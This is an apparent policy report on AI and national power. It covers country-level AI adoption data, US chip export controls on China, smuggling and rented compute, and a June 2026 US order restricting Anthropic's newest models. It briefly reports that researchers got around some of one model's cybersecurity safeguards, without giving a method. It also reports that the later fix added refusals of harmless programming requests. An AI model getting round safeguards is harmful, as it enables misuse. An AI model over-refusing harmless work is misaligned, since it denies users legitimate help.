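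Countries' AI computing power almost certainly correlates strongly with their scores on a standard index of national power, since the United States and China would probably come top of both lists. But rich and powerful states can afford more chips, so their power may explain their chips, rather than the reverse. And if both measures were exactly proportional to GDP, they would correlate perfectly even if chips had no effect on power.

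Some AI indices make this problem worse by including power in the measure. BCG's compute score depends partly on access to advanced chips, which BCG rates at 1 for countries that face no formal barriers and at 0.75 or 0.5 for those under export controls. The United States imposes those controls, so a low score may reflect American power over a country as well as the country's own weakness in AI. BCG also doesn't adjust for population or the size of the economy, because it argues that scale is what matters in supplying AI. That is reasonable for its purpose, but it favors large countries.

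Better evidence would come from a country whose supply of chips changed for reasons unrelated to its power. One could then see whether it became better at getting its way. Export controls change the supply, but they don't meet this condition, because Washington aimed them at China for being a powerful rival. There has also been little time for an effect to appear. If the world's stock of AI computing power grows by a factor of 2.6 each year, more than 60 per cent of it is less than a year old.

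## Measurements of who uses which models and what they gain

A country can use AI heavily without owning many chips or building any good models, and a country that has both may not be among the heaviest users. The United States has most of the best models and about seven times as much AI computing power as China, but in the second quarter of 2026 it ranked only 21st for the share of its working-age people who used generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code.

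### Use by country

That ranking is Microsoft's. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) counts as a user anyone aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. The company adjusts anonymised data from its own software for differences between countries in devices, internet access and population. The table's 2025 figures come from an earlier edition, *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026). The latest figures come from two news reports, RYT9's summary in Thai (2026) and 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

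| Share using generative AI | First half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 58.6% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 26.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Global North | 22.9% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| World | 15.1% | 17.8% | 18.8% |

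None of the twenty economies that rank above the United States in AI use has a frontier developer, though a few, such as France and South Korea, train their own models. Microsoft concludes that leading in innovation and infrastructure does not by itself lead to wide use, much as Ding's theory of diffusion would predict.

Microsoft attributes the rise in South Korea's AI adoption to government policy, a craze for cartoon-style images made with ChatGPT, and American models becoming much better at Korean. On a test based on the Korean university entrance exam, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100.

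Microsoft's figures are weakest for China, the country that matters most to the comparison with America. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) warns that coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China, and that the measure leaves out AI built into other software. China did not make Microsoft's top thirty in the first half of 2025, when the cut-off was about 25 per cent. But the 515 million users China had by that June would be over a third of its people of all ages. Microsoft's ranking therefore can't show whether Americans use AI more than Chinese people do.

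*How people are using GenAI chatbots* (Mollins, Descubes, Aranda and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial check for other countries. It counts unique visitors to the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites in the members of the Global Partnership on AI, a group linked to the OECD that does not include China. Average use rose from about 18 per cent of the population in January 2025 to 28 per cent a year later. Its figure for Singapore is 63 per cent, almost the same as Microsoft's. But website counts probably miss a growing share of use. ChatGPT's web traffic grew 1.5 times in the year to November 2025, while its weekly users roughly tripled, according to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption*, which suggests that people were moving to the phone app.

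The companies also disagree about whether poor countries are catching up. Microsoft says the gap is widening, while OpenAI, in *From asking to doing* (2026), says it is closing. Microsoft compares the share of people who use AI, whereas OpenAI ranks countries by messages per person and counts only accounts that individuals manage. Microsoft's gap grew from 9.8 to 12.6 percentage points, but the ratio barely changed. People in the Global North were about 1.75 times as likely as those in the Global South to use AI in early 2025 and 1.78 times as likely a year later. Much of the gap reflects unequal internet access. Dividing Microsoft's figures for early 2026 by the share of people online gives about 31 per cent in the North and 23 per cent in the South, a ratio of 1.3.

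Income explains much of the rest. In September 2025 Anthropic found that a country with 1 per cent higher GDP per person had about 0.7 per cent higher use of Claude per working-age person. If that relationship holds, a country with twice the GDP per person of another would use Claude about 1.6 times as much per working-age person. There are large exceptions. Tarre (2026), in *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says*, reports that Australians use Claude more than six times as much as their country's population would predict, and Anthropic listed India second in total use in January 2026. The general pattern raises the same problem as counting chips, because wealth may explain both a country's AI use and its power.

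User counts also don't measure how people use the models. Someone who asked for one recipe in three months counts the same as a programmer who directs AI agents all day. OpenAI's *Ending the capability overhang* compares more than 70 countries and finds that people in the leading ones use three times as much of its models' "thinking capabilities", or reasoning. Vietnam and Pakistan are among the heaviest users of OpenAI's agentic tools, so intensive use isn't confined to rich countries.

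Official surveys of firms are closer to what matters for national output, and their results can differ greatly from measures of individual use. By Microsoft's measure, 28.7 per cent of Danes and 28.5 per cent of Poles used AI in late 2025. But in Eurostat's 2025 survey of firms with at least ten employees, 42 per cent of Danish firms used AI and only about 8 per cent of Polish ones. The survey also covers older kinds of AI, such as speech recognition, and counts a firm where one department tried a chatbot the same as one that reorganised itself around AI. Even so, the fivefold difference between firms is a good reason not to read Microsoft's table as a ranking of economic benefit.

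### American and Chinese models

Whether most of the world uses American or Chinese models depends on the measure. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) shows that American companies dominate visits to generative AI websites. ChatGPT's share of visits fell by more than 20 percentage points in the year to May 2026, but most of that loss went to Google's Gemini. BCG's figures are more favourable to China.

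| What is counted | Result | What the count leaves out | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to generative AI websites, May 2026 | ChatGPT about 53%, Gemini 27–28% | Phone apps, AI inside other software | Similarweb |
| DeepSeek's market share, late 2025 | China 89%, Belarus 56%, Cuba 49%, Russia 43% | Other Chinese models | Microsoft |
| Downloads of open models, late 2025 | Chinese models ahead of American ones | Closed models, and how much anyone uses a download | BCG |
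| Text processed, second quarter of 2026 (projection) | China over half of the world total | What the text is worth | BCG |

Web traffic probably overstates the American share. Mollins and colleagues find that the three big American chatbots account for essentially all chatbot traffic in the countries they study, but only because people who visit another site almost always visit one of these too. Someone who uses DeepSeek every day and ChatGPT once a month appears in their data only as a user of an American model. Web traffic data also omit firms' use of open-weight models on their own machines.

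Download counts don't measure how much a model is used. A researcher may download ten models and use none of them, while a single copy of another may serve a million customers. The counts also don't show where a model runs, which may be on rented American servers.

The amount of text models process is the most striking figure in China's favour, given that China has about 17 per cent of the world's people. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers usually charge per million tokens. BCG puts the price of a million tokens at $1.71 for Kimi K2.6, China's top model in May 2026, and $11.25 for GPT-5.5, the top American model. If China processed half the world's tokens at Kimi's price and everyone else paid GPT-5.5's price, China would account for only 13 per cent of the spending. Low-priced text can still be useful, so spending may understate China's benefit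 as much as token counts overstate it.

DeepSeek's 89 per cent in China cannot be its share of all AI use there, because Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance, had more monthly users by the autumn of 2025. The regional pattern is more informative, with few DeepSeek users in North America and Europe, where American services are easy to get, and many in countries where those services are restricted. Microsoft estimates that people in Africa, where the Chinese company Huawei helped promote DeepSeek's free chatbot, use it two to four times as much as people in other regions.

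Restrictions on American services do not seem to have kept people from using AI. According to Microsoft, Iran, Belarus and Russia were among the fifteen economies where use grew fastest between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, with increases of 25 to 31 per cent. These numbers are rough because coverage is thin, and they don't measure what Russian or Iranian firms could have done with better models.

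Allies rely on American models much more heavily, including inside government. In November 2026 Computer Weekly reported a British Cabinet Office finding that ten of eleven AI tools rely on American models. Britain is also one of the largest markets outside the United States for the business version of ChatGPT, as Tech.eu reported in *UK and Germany among countries with highest ChatGPT enterprise customers, says OpenAI* (2025). The Cabinet Office's count does not measure how long each tool would take to switch to another model, and a slow switch for one tool in the tax system could matter more than switching the other nine.

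### What programmers produce with AI

The effect of AI use on output is easiest to trace in software, because programmers use AI heavily and their work leaves records. On GitHub, the main site where programmers store code, uploads in early 2026 were 78 per cent higher than a year earlier and new projects were up 45 per cent, according to Microsoft, which owns the site. Pull requests (proposed changes to a program) from AI agents rose from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026.

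*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with the help of AI. Pull requests per developer did double, and the firm did not later reverse a larger share of them. But the developers knew the target and could have met it by making each pull request half as big, which the reversal rate would not reveal.

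Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match. At the top of that range, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before. Some of the extra code may improve existing products in ways that a count of releases misses. Still, the flat downloads suggest that users wanted little of the additional software or had not yet found it.

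National estimates depend heavily on the choice of measure. Economists often estimate a technology's effect on an economy by multiplying the share of output it affects by the gain within that share. Suppose software makes up 3 per cent of a country's output. If the gain is the 180 per cent rise in coding, AI adds 5.4 per cent to national output through software alone. If the gain is the 30 per cent rise in releases, AI adds 0.9 per cent, and if nobody uses the new releases, it adds almost nothing.

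### Estimates of national growth

The British government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, published in January 2025, said that AI could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030. *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report* (Stan, 2026) describes how the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in October 2026 that the number came from a 2023 report that Google commissioned from the consultancy Public First. The government's own model now gives £55 billion to £140 billion in 2030, with a central estimate of £120 billion. Narayan called the new figures "hugely uncertain" and did not withdraw the old one.

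Britain's economy produces about £3 trillion a year, so the central estimate has fallen from 13 per cent of output to 4 per cent. The new range is based on the assumption that AI adoption and investment in data add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to productivity growth, and the totals are roughly what four years of that extra growth would produce.

Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in an OECD paper on the G7 economies, estimate the same range of gains for Britain and the United States over ten years, and gains up to 50 per cent smaller for some other members. They attribute the differences to each country's mix of industries and speed of adoption, not to who builds the models. On those assumptions, Britain gains about as much from American AI as America does. The economist Daron Acemoglu was far less optimistic in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), estimating a total productivity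 gain of under 0.7 per cent over a decade. He assumed that AI could profitably do only a small share of work, which was easier to defend with the models of 2023 than with today's.

All of these are projections, not observations of how countries grew after adopting AI. Taken at face value, they imply that a country that went entirely without AI while its rivals adopted it would fall behind by perhaps 2 to 5 per cent of output by 2030. That loss would be painful, about the size of a recession, but it would not turn a strong state into a weak one. If the same difference in growth lasted twenty years, the rivals' productivity would be 8 to 29 per cent higher than without AI, and the upper end of that range could well change which countries can afford what. Estimates of output don't include the harm to armed forces and cyber defence, which could come much sooner.

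### Any good model or the best one

The British range allows a rough estimate of how much of this a country would lose if it had to use a good model instead of the best. Open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months on general tests. If a country that relied on them got every benefit of AI four months late, it would always be missing a third of a year's extra growth. That is 0.13 to 0.43 per cent of output, or about £4 billion to £13 billion a year for Britain, which is less than a tenth of the total gain the government expects by 2030. On this estimate, more than nine-tenths of the economic benefit comes from having any good model and using it widely.

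The calculation assumes that a model's value to a firm doesn't depend on which models its competitors use. If Leicht is right that firms can lose to competitors with slightly better AI, the loss from a four-month lag could be far larger. The calculation also assumes that an open-weight model matches the frontier of four months earlier at every task, which Kimi K3's failure to complete any browser exploits contradicts.

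People's choices of model suggest that the best models matter for some work but not for most. Anthropic (2026) reports that its Opus models, among its most capable, handled 54 per cent of sessions in its programming tool but only 10 per cent in its chat and office products. Those shares reflect default settings and subscription limits as well as users' judgement. Conversations about the tasks of better-paid occupations also use more computing power. Marketing managers earn about twice as much as editors, and conversations about marketing managers' tasks use about 2.5 times as many tokens. The advantage of the best models is therefore probably concentrated in software and other highly paid work, which may matter more to a country than its share of output suggests.

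Prices support the same conclusion. GPT-5.5 costs more than six times as much per token as Kimi K2.6, and many customers still pay for it. Some surely do so because they trust the supplier or want to avoid a Chinese one, so the price difference is only a rough measure of how much more a better model can do.

For smaller languages, the best models may be the only good ones. Korean users of GPT-3.5 had access to a famous model, but it was nearly useless for a Korean exam. If only the most advanced models handle a country's language well, the country would lose much more than a tenth of the benefit if it had to use a weaker model, unless it had already adapted an open-weight model to its language.

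Usage figures alone cannot be used to measure the premium, because well-run firms tend to choose better models and would probably outperform their rivals anyway. A randomised trial would provide stronger evidence. It would give some firms or ministries the best hosted model and comparable ones a good open-weight model, then compare what they had finished after six months. The trial would have to measure finished services or sales instead of code or messages, and run long enough for each group to reorganise its work. The comparison with China also needs data from inside Chinese firms, which Microsoft's software and American chatbot traffic cannot provide.

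## What export controls on chips have shown

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep its best AI chips out of China. This is the closest case to an experiment in denying computing power to a rival, but it is a messy one because the US government has changed the rules almost every year and Chinese companies have found ways around most of them.

### Which chips the rules cover

The October 2022 rule required a licence for chips that exceeded thresholds for both arithmetic speed and the speed at which chips exchange data with each other. It covered Nvidia's A100, then widely used for training. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which did arithmetic about as well as the A100 and H100 but exchanged data slowly enough to be exported without a licence. In October 2023 the Commerce Department tightened the limit on arithmetic. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15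 per cent of the H200's arithmetic power but reads its memory very fast, so it is better suited to running models than training them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates how many of these chips China bought legally.

| Nvidia chip | Legal sales to China | Chips sold | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
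| H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | After October 2023, to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

In the first year of export controls, China legally bought more than twice as much computing power from Nvidia as in the previous two years. The controls did not seriously limit imports of training chips until late 2023.

US export rules measure a chip's computing power by its total processing performance, which is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. In January 2026 the US government began to consider licences case by case for chips scoring below 21,000, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). The H200 qualifies for this review, but Nvidia's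 newer Blackwell chips do not. The conditions include third-party testing, a ban on military use and a cap on the volume sold.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended licensing to the whole world, with countries sorted into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could buy chips almost freely, most other countries faced caps, and China, Russia and others under American arms embargoes could buy practically none. The rule also controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, roughly what 30,000 H100s can do in three months. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recounts.

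The control on model weights formally ended only on 19 November 2026, with a new rule about rented chips. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, says the rule should stop Chinese companies from using data centres in third countries to get round earlier rules. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know a data centre will give companies headquartered in China more than 12 million points of processing performance in total, equivalent to about 760 H100 chips. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of these chips, so the rule covers almost any serious development work. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

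### Why Huawei cannot fill the gap

Controls on chips would achieve little if China could make its own, so the United States and its allies also restrict chipmaking equipment. ASML cannot sell China its most advanced lithography machines, so SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has to use older ones and print the finest layers in several passes. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as TSMC's.

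Extra passes also bring more defects, and one defect can ruin a whole die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. If defects fall at random, with D of them per square centimetre, the share of working dies of area A is

yield = e^(−DA)

Huawei recently shrank its dies from about 6.65 to 4 square centimetres. If there were one defect for every five square centimetres (an invented figure), the smaller size would raise the yield, the share of dies that work, from 26 to 45 per cent, but each die would have less computing power.

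Memory is an even tighter limit for now. An AI chip needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and the United States restricted exports of these in December 2024. By then, Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks, enough for one to two million Huawei chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. It thinks Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips this year, of which only about 240,000 will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory and half will use a slower kind of memory.

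Those 1.5 million chips have as much computing power as about 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips for the same year equal 23 million H100s, so Huawei produces less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. Using only Chinese memory, Huawei could produce around 1 per cent as much until 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory that year, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

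Estimates of how many advanced AI chips Huawei makes vary widely. An American official said in mid-2025 that it could make at most 200,000 that year, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. Epoch AI now puts the figure at 800,000, many of them built with foreign parts. CFR, the think tank where Segal works, had treated 800,000 as a very aggressive assumption when it argued for keeping the controls. Its main conclusion still holds, because it calculated that even this many would give Huawei only about 5 per cent of Nvidia's computing power. David Feith of the Hudson Institute uses an even lower estimate, 1 to 2 per cent of American output in 2026.

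The more optimistic estimates of Chinese production are mostly for dies. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, calculates that SMIC could make tens of millions of AI dies a year if it gave them all of its advanced capacity. That estimate is compatible with Epoch AI's figures because a die is not much use without fast memory. But China's output of usable chips could grow quickly if its memory makers improved faster than Epoch AI expects.

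### Smuggled and rented chips

China has much more computing power than its own factories could provide. ChinaTalk adds up the computing power from each source, but some of its estimates are wide ranges because little is known about those sources.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
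| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about a seventh of the world's stock. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on what Chinese developers need to train and run their models, gives almost the same number.

Smuggling may be even larger than the table suggests. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts it at 660,000, mainly because it assumes that smugglers carried more of the newest chips. Public allegations by prosecutors and journalists total nearly 300,000. Trade statistics also suggest extensive smuggling. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) attributes the problem to the design of the controls,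 which depend on knowing where a chip goes after its sale and who uses it but provide no way to find out.

Rented chips were the largest source, and American rules generally allowed this until November 2026. Companies in Southeast Asia bought the newest Nvidia chips and let Chinese customers use them over the internet. Chinese developers' reaction to the November rule suggests that they trained large models this way, though ChinaTalk doubts that they could, because sending data over long distances causes delays.

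### Distillation and the release schedule

Distillation can partly substitute for chips, because the developer of the student model benefits from computing power that someone else paid for. But the developer has to keep getting answers from the teacher, which is usually a hosted model whose owner can close suspicious accounts.

OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at preventing distillation of their models, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources. The Chinese developer Z.AI missed its November 2026 release date for GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion weights, partly because of safeguards against distillation. The new limits on rented chips could delay the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if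 it loses all its overseas computing power.

If Moonshot went from releasing a model every six months to releasing one every year, the average age of its newest model would rise from three months to six. Its users would fall a further three months behind the frontier on average, even if each new model were as close to the frontier on release day as before. If capability doubles every 3.5 months, the ratio of the best models' capability to that of the model these users have would grow by a factor of 1.8.

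These expectations come from anonymous insiders, and a company that misses a deadline has a reason to blame Washington. But they fit what Chinese developers have said and done for years. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek later tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

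Z.AI has also shown how a developer can adapt to the controls. In late November it released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion weights that it says matches models about three times as large. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out that the controls cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained.

### Studies of firms and programmers

Economists have looked for the effects of export controls by comparing Chinese firms with each other. The best-designed study uses an older rule. In 2006 the United States proposed restricting 77 categories of goods with military uses, but it dropped 18 before the rule took effect in 2007. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares firms that had imported the restricted goods with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

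The restricted firms' imports of these goods from all countries fell by 55 per cent, so they did not simply switch to other foreign suppliers. Their spending on research rose by 49 per cent and their patent applications by 41 per cent. Patent applications in the restricted technologies more than quadrupled among Chinese companies that had supplied such goods to the restricted firms.

This is good evidence that controls can encourage research in the country they target, but weaker evidence about AI chips. American officials dropped the 18 categories partly because other countries sold similar goods, and that alone may have given the comparison firms less need to innovate. Patent applications also don't show that firms can make working products, and few of the goods restricted in 2007 were probably as hard to copy as an advanced lithography machine.

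The Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence for nearly all American goods. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, find that listing cut a Chinese firm's revenue by 58 per cent, its assets by 36 per cent and its workforce by 33 per cent, but did not make it less solvent. They could not track whether listed firms moved business into new, related companies. If many did, the real losses were smaller.

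Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, find that being put on the Entity List raised patent applications and research spending at companies on China's stock exchanges between 2017 and 2022. Some economists have instead found that companies on the Entity List produced fewer and worse patents after foreign partners stopped collaborating with them.

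In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) counted how often programmers on GitHub copied language-model projects before and after four American policy announcements between August 2022 and December 2024. Weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 among Chinese programmers and by 0.012 among American ones. Chinese researchers also published more, relative to Americans, on making models cheaper to train and run.

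The GitHub result is less reliable than it appears. The study infers a programmer's country from the time of day and assigns everything up to about 17:00 to China. GitHub records times in UTC, so a copy made in Paris at noon or in New York at nine in the morning counts as Chinese. DeepSeek also released its V3 model 24 days after the last of the four announcements, which could have drawn programmers to open models even without the export controls.

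There is no comparable study of how good the models are. The chip controls affected every Chinese developer at once, so there are no unaffected ones to compare them with.

### China without the controls

CFR, CEPA and Feith each hold a version of the view that the controls have preserved the American lead. Another reading of the evidence is that the controls have pushed China towards efficient models, domestic chips and open weights. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* finds that the controls have made limited progress towards their goals and have "clearly accelerated" China's drive for self-reliance. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that Chinese laboratories are adapting to the limits on hardware rather than being held back by them.

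The claim that the controls preserved the lead assumes that China would otherwise have bought many more chips. Before the controls, China provided roughly 20 to 25 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Suppose the world's stock would have been 20 million H100-equivalents with or without the controls, because Nvidia could sell everything it made. The next table compares the stock China would have had at three possible shares of that total with ChinaTalk's estimate of its actual stock, 2.8 million. The delay is how long China's stock would take to make up the difference if it grew by a factor of 2.6 a year, as the world's does.

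| China's share without controls | Chips it would have | Loss from the controls | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3 million | 7% | 1 month |
| 25% | 5 million | 44% | 7 months |
| 35% | 7 million | 60% | 12 months |

Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average, but the controls may explain much less than the whole gap. Developers who rely on distillation would be behind with any number of chips, and if China has 4.8 million H100-equivalents, the top of ChinaTalk's range, the loss in the middle row almost disappears. British, French and Japanese developers can buy any chip Nvidia sells, and they trail the Chinese. Access to chips isn't enough, though China has far more AI researchers than those countries and might have made better use of them.

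The other reading assumes that China would not have supported its own chipmakers without the controls. But China's government adopted a national semiconductor policy in 2014, eight years before the chip controls, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), and it would probably have supported Huawei and SMIC anyway. The controls did add customers. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have all ordered Huawei's AI chips, and Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). These customers would be unlikely to have bought so many if they could have relied on getting better chips from Nvidia.

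The argument that the controls made Chinese models efficient rests heavily on DeepSeek, which trained a leading model on a few thousand H800s. But those chips were legal and nearly as powerful as H100s, so DeepSeek's success is weak evidence of what a developer can do under the tighter rules that followed. American developers are also short of chips and work hard on efficiency.

The link between chip controls and open weights is weaker still. A developer without enough chips to serve customers worldwide has a reason to let them run its models themselves. But publishing weights is also an ordinary way for a follower to undercut a leader, as Meta did in 2023, when it had unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips.

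*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) argues from history that export controls have rarely stopped a technology from spreading in the long run, and that any gap in performance is unlikely to last. In the near future, however, its own figures show Huawei's capacity falling relative to Nvidia's, from 5.3 per cent in 2025 to 2.2 per cent in 2027.

The two readings are partly about different periods. The controls have almost certainly left China with less computing power than it would have had, and they will probably also let it do without Nvidia sooner. The shortage matters more if the next few years of AI research settle which country is more powerful. But if the contest lasts decades, as Ding expects, a strong Chinese chip industry could matter more than a few months' delay in the 2020s.

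More data from the same country will not easily settle the size of either effect. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the October 2022 controls, and it transformed demand for chips and models in China just as the controls restricted supply. The effect of the November 2026 rule will be hard to isolate for a similar reason. If Moonshot slows down in 2027, the cause could be the loss of rented chips or the better safeguards against distillation, because the two arrived together.

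### Selling chips for influence

In July 2025 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, gave a different reason for letting Nvidia sell to China. He wanted to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. This policy deliberately pursues Hirschman's influence effect, and so far it has failed. China restricted imports of the H20 after Washington allowed them again, and Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen to zero. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* concludes that H200 sales would help Chinese developers in the short term without changing China's push for its own chips. After losing its supply once, Beijing apparently would rather use worse chips than become dependent again.

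Countries with no chip industry of their own have less choice. To get Nvidia's chips, the United Arab Emirates agreed to remove Huawei equipment and promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years, according to Fudan University. The sum is more than twice the country's annual output, so the UAE may never invest all of it, and some would have gone to the United States anyway. The agreement to remove Huawei equipment is better evidence of American leverage, because a buyer with an equally good alternative would have had little reason to make that political concession.

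A draft rule from early 2026 would have applied this approach worldwide. It would have required buyers of more than 200,000 Nvidia GB300 chips to obtain security guarantees from their governments and to invest in American AI. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, objected that licensing on this scale looked more like a way to bargain with allies than a security measure. The Trump administration withdrew the draft in March.

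The November rule also puts pressure on third countries by requiring licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers. A Malaysian data centre that rents chips to Chinese companies now risks losing its next delivery. Within weeks, The Business Times reported that data centres in Asia were approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the hourly price of renting an Nvidia B300 had fallen by 7 per cent since the end of October.

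## What happened when the United States cut off foreign users in June 2026

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that day, including Americans, and the public had no access to Fable 5 for 18 days. A developer can withdraw a hosted model in an evening, whereas export controls on chips work slowly because a country keeps the chips it has already bought.

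### From release to restoration

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 is meant for the general public and blocks many cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 blocks fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to its Project Glasswing partners, selected organisations that defend important software.

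The government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, cites press reports that officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily for all users and gave it about ninety minutes to decide. The formal order to cut off foreign users arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. It also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, it cut off everyone's access to the models but kept its older ones available.

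devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public* describes how this looked to customers. The programmer Simon Willison logged one last successful request before the service began returning errors. Vercel, which passes software developers' requests on to many companies' models, told its customers that it didn't know if or when access would return.

On 26 June a second letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The exemption covered only Mythos 5, which Anthropic then restored to some American organisations. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Lutnick credited "significant progress" in the negotiations. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The public began to regain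 access to Fable 5 the next day.

By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also causes more refusals of harmless programming requests. The company had promised the government earlier access to new models for testing, quick reports of misuse, and computing power for government research. Some of these commitments continued older arrangements.

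OpenAI accepted a milder restriction without an export order. At the government's request, it released its new GPT-5.6 models on 26 June only to about twenty partners the government had cleared. Information Matters reports in *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* that everyone else got the models twelve days later, so British organisations waited no longer than American ones outside the group. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

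### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department usually controls exports through public rules, but it can also privately notify a company, in an "is-informed" letter, that it needs a licence for certain exports. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule would need (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has sent these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers.

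The letter to Anthropic was far broader. It required a licence for exports "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The "foreign person" clause relies on the "deemed export" rule, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country.

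Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the letter's two legal grounds. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department had never used this power before, according to an expert cited in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn. The second is a regulation against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. That regulation seems like it could more easily justify a ban on Chinese users than a ban on Canadian users.

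The lawfulness of the order depends partly on what it controlled. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities.

| What the order might control | Whom it would affect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees of Anthropic | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Dangerous outputs, such as help with cyberattacks | Foreigners who obtain those outputs | A ban on all foreign use goes much further |
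| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Remote use of software has not usually counted as an export |

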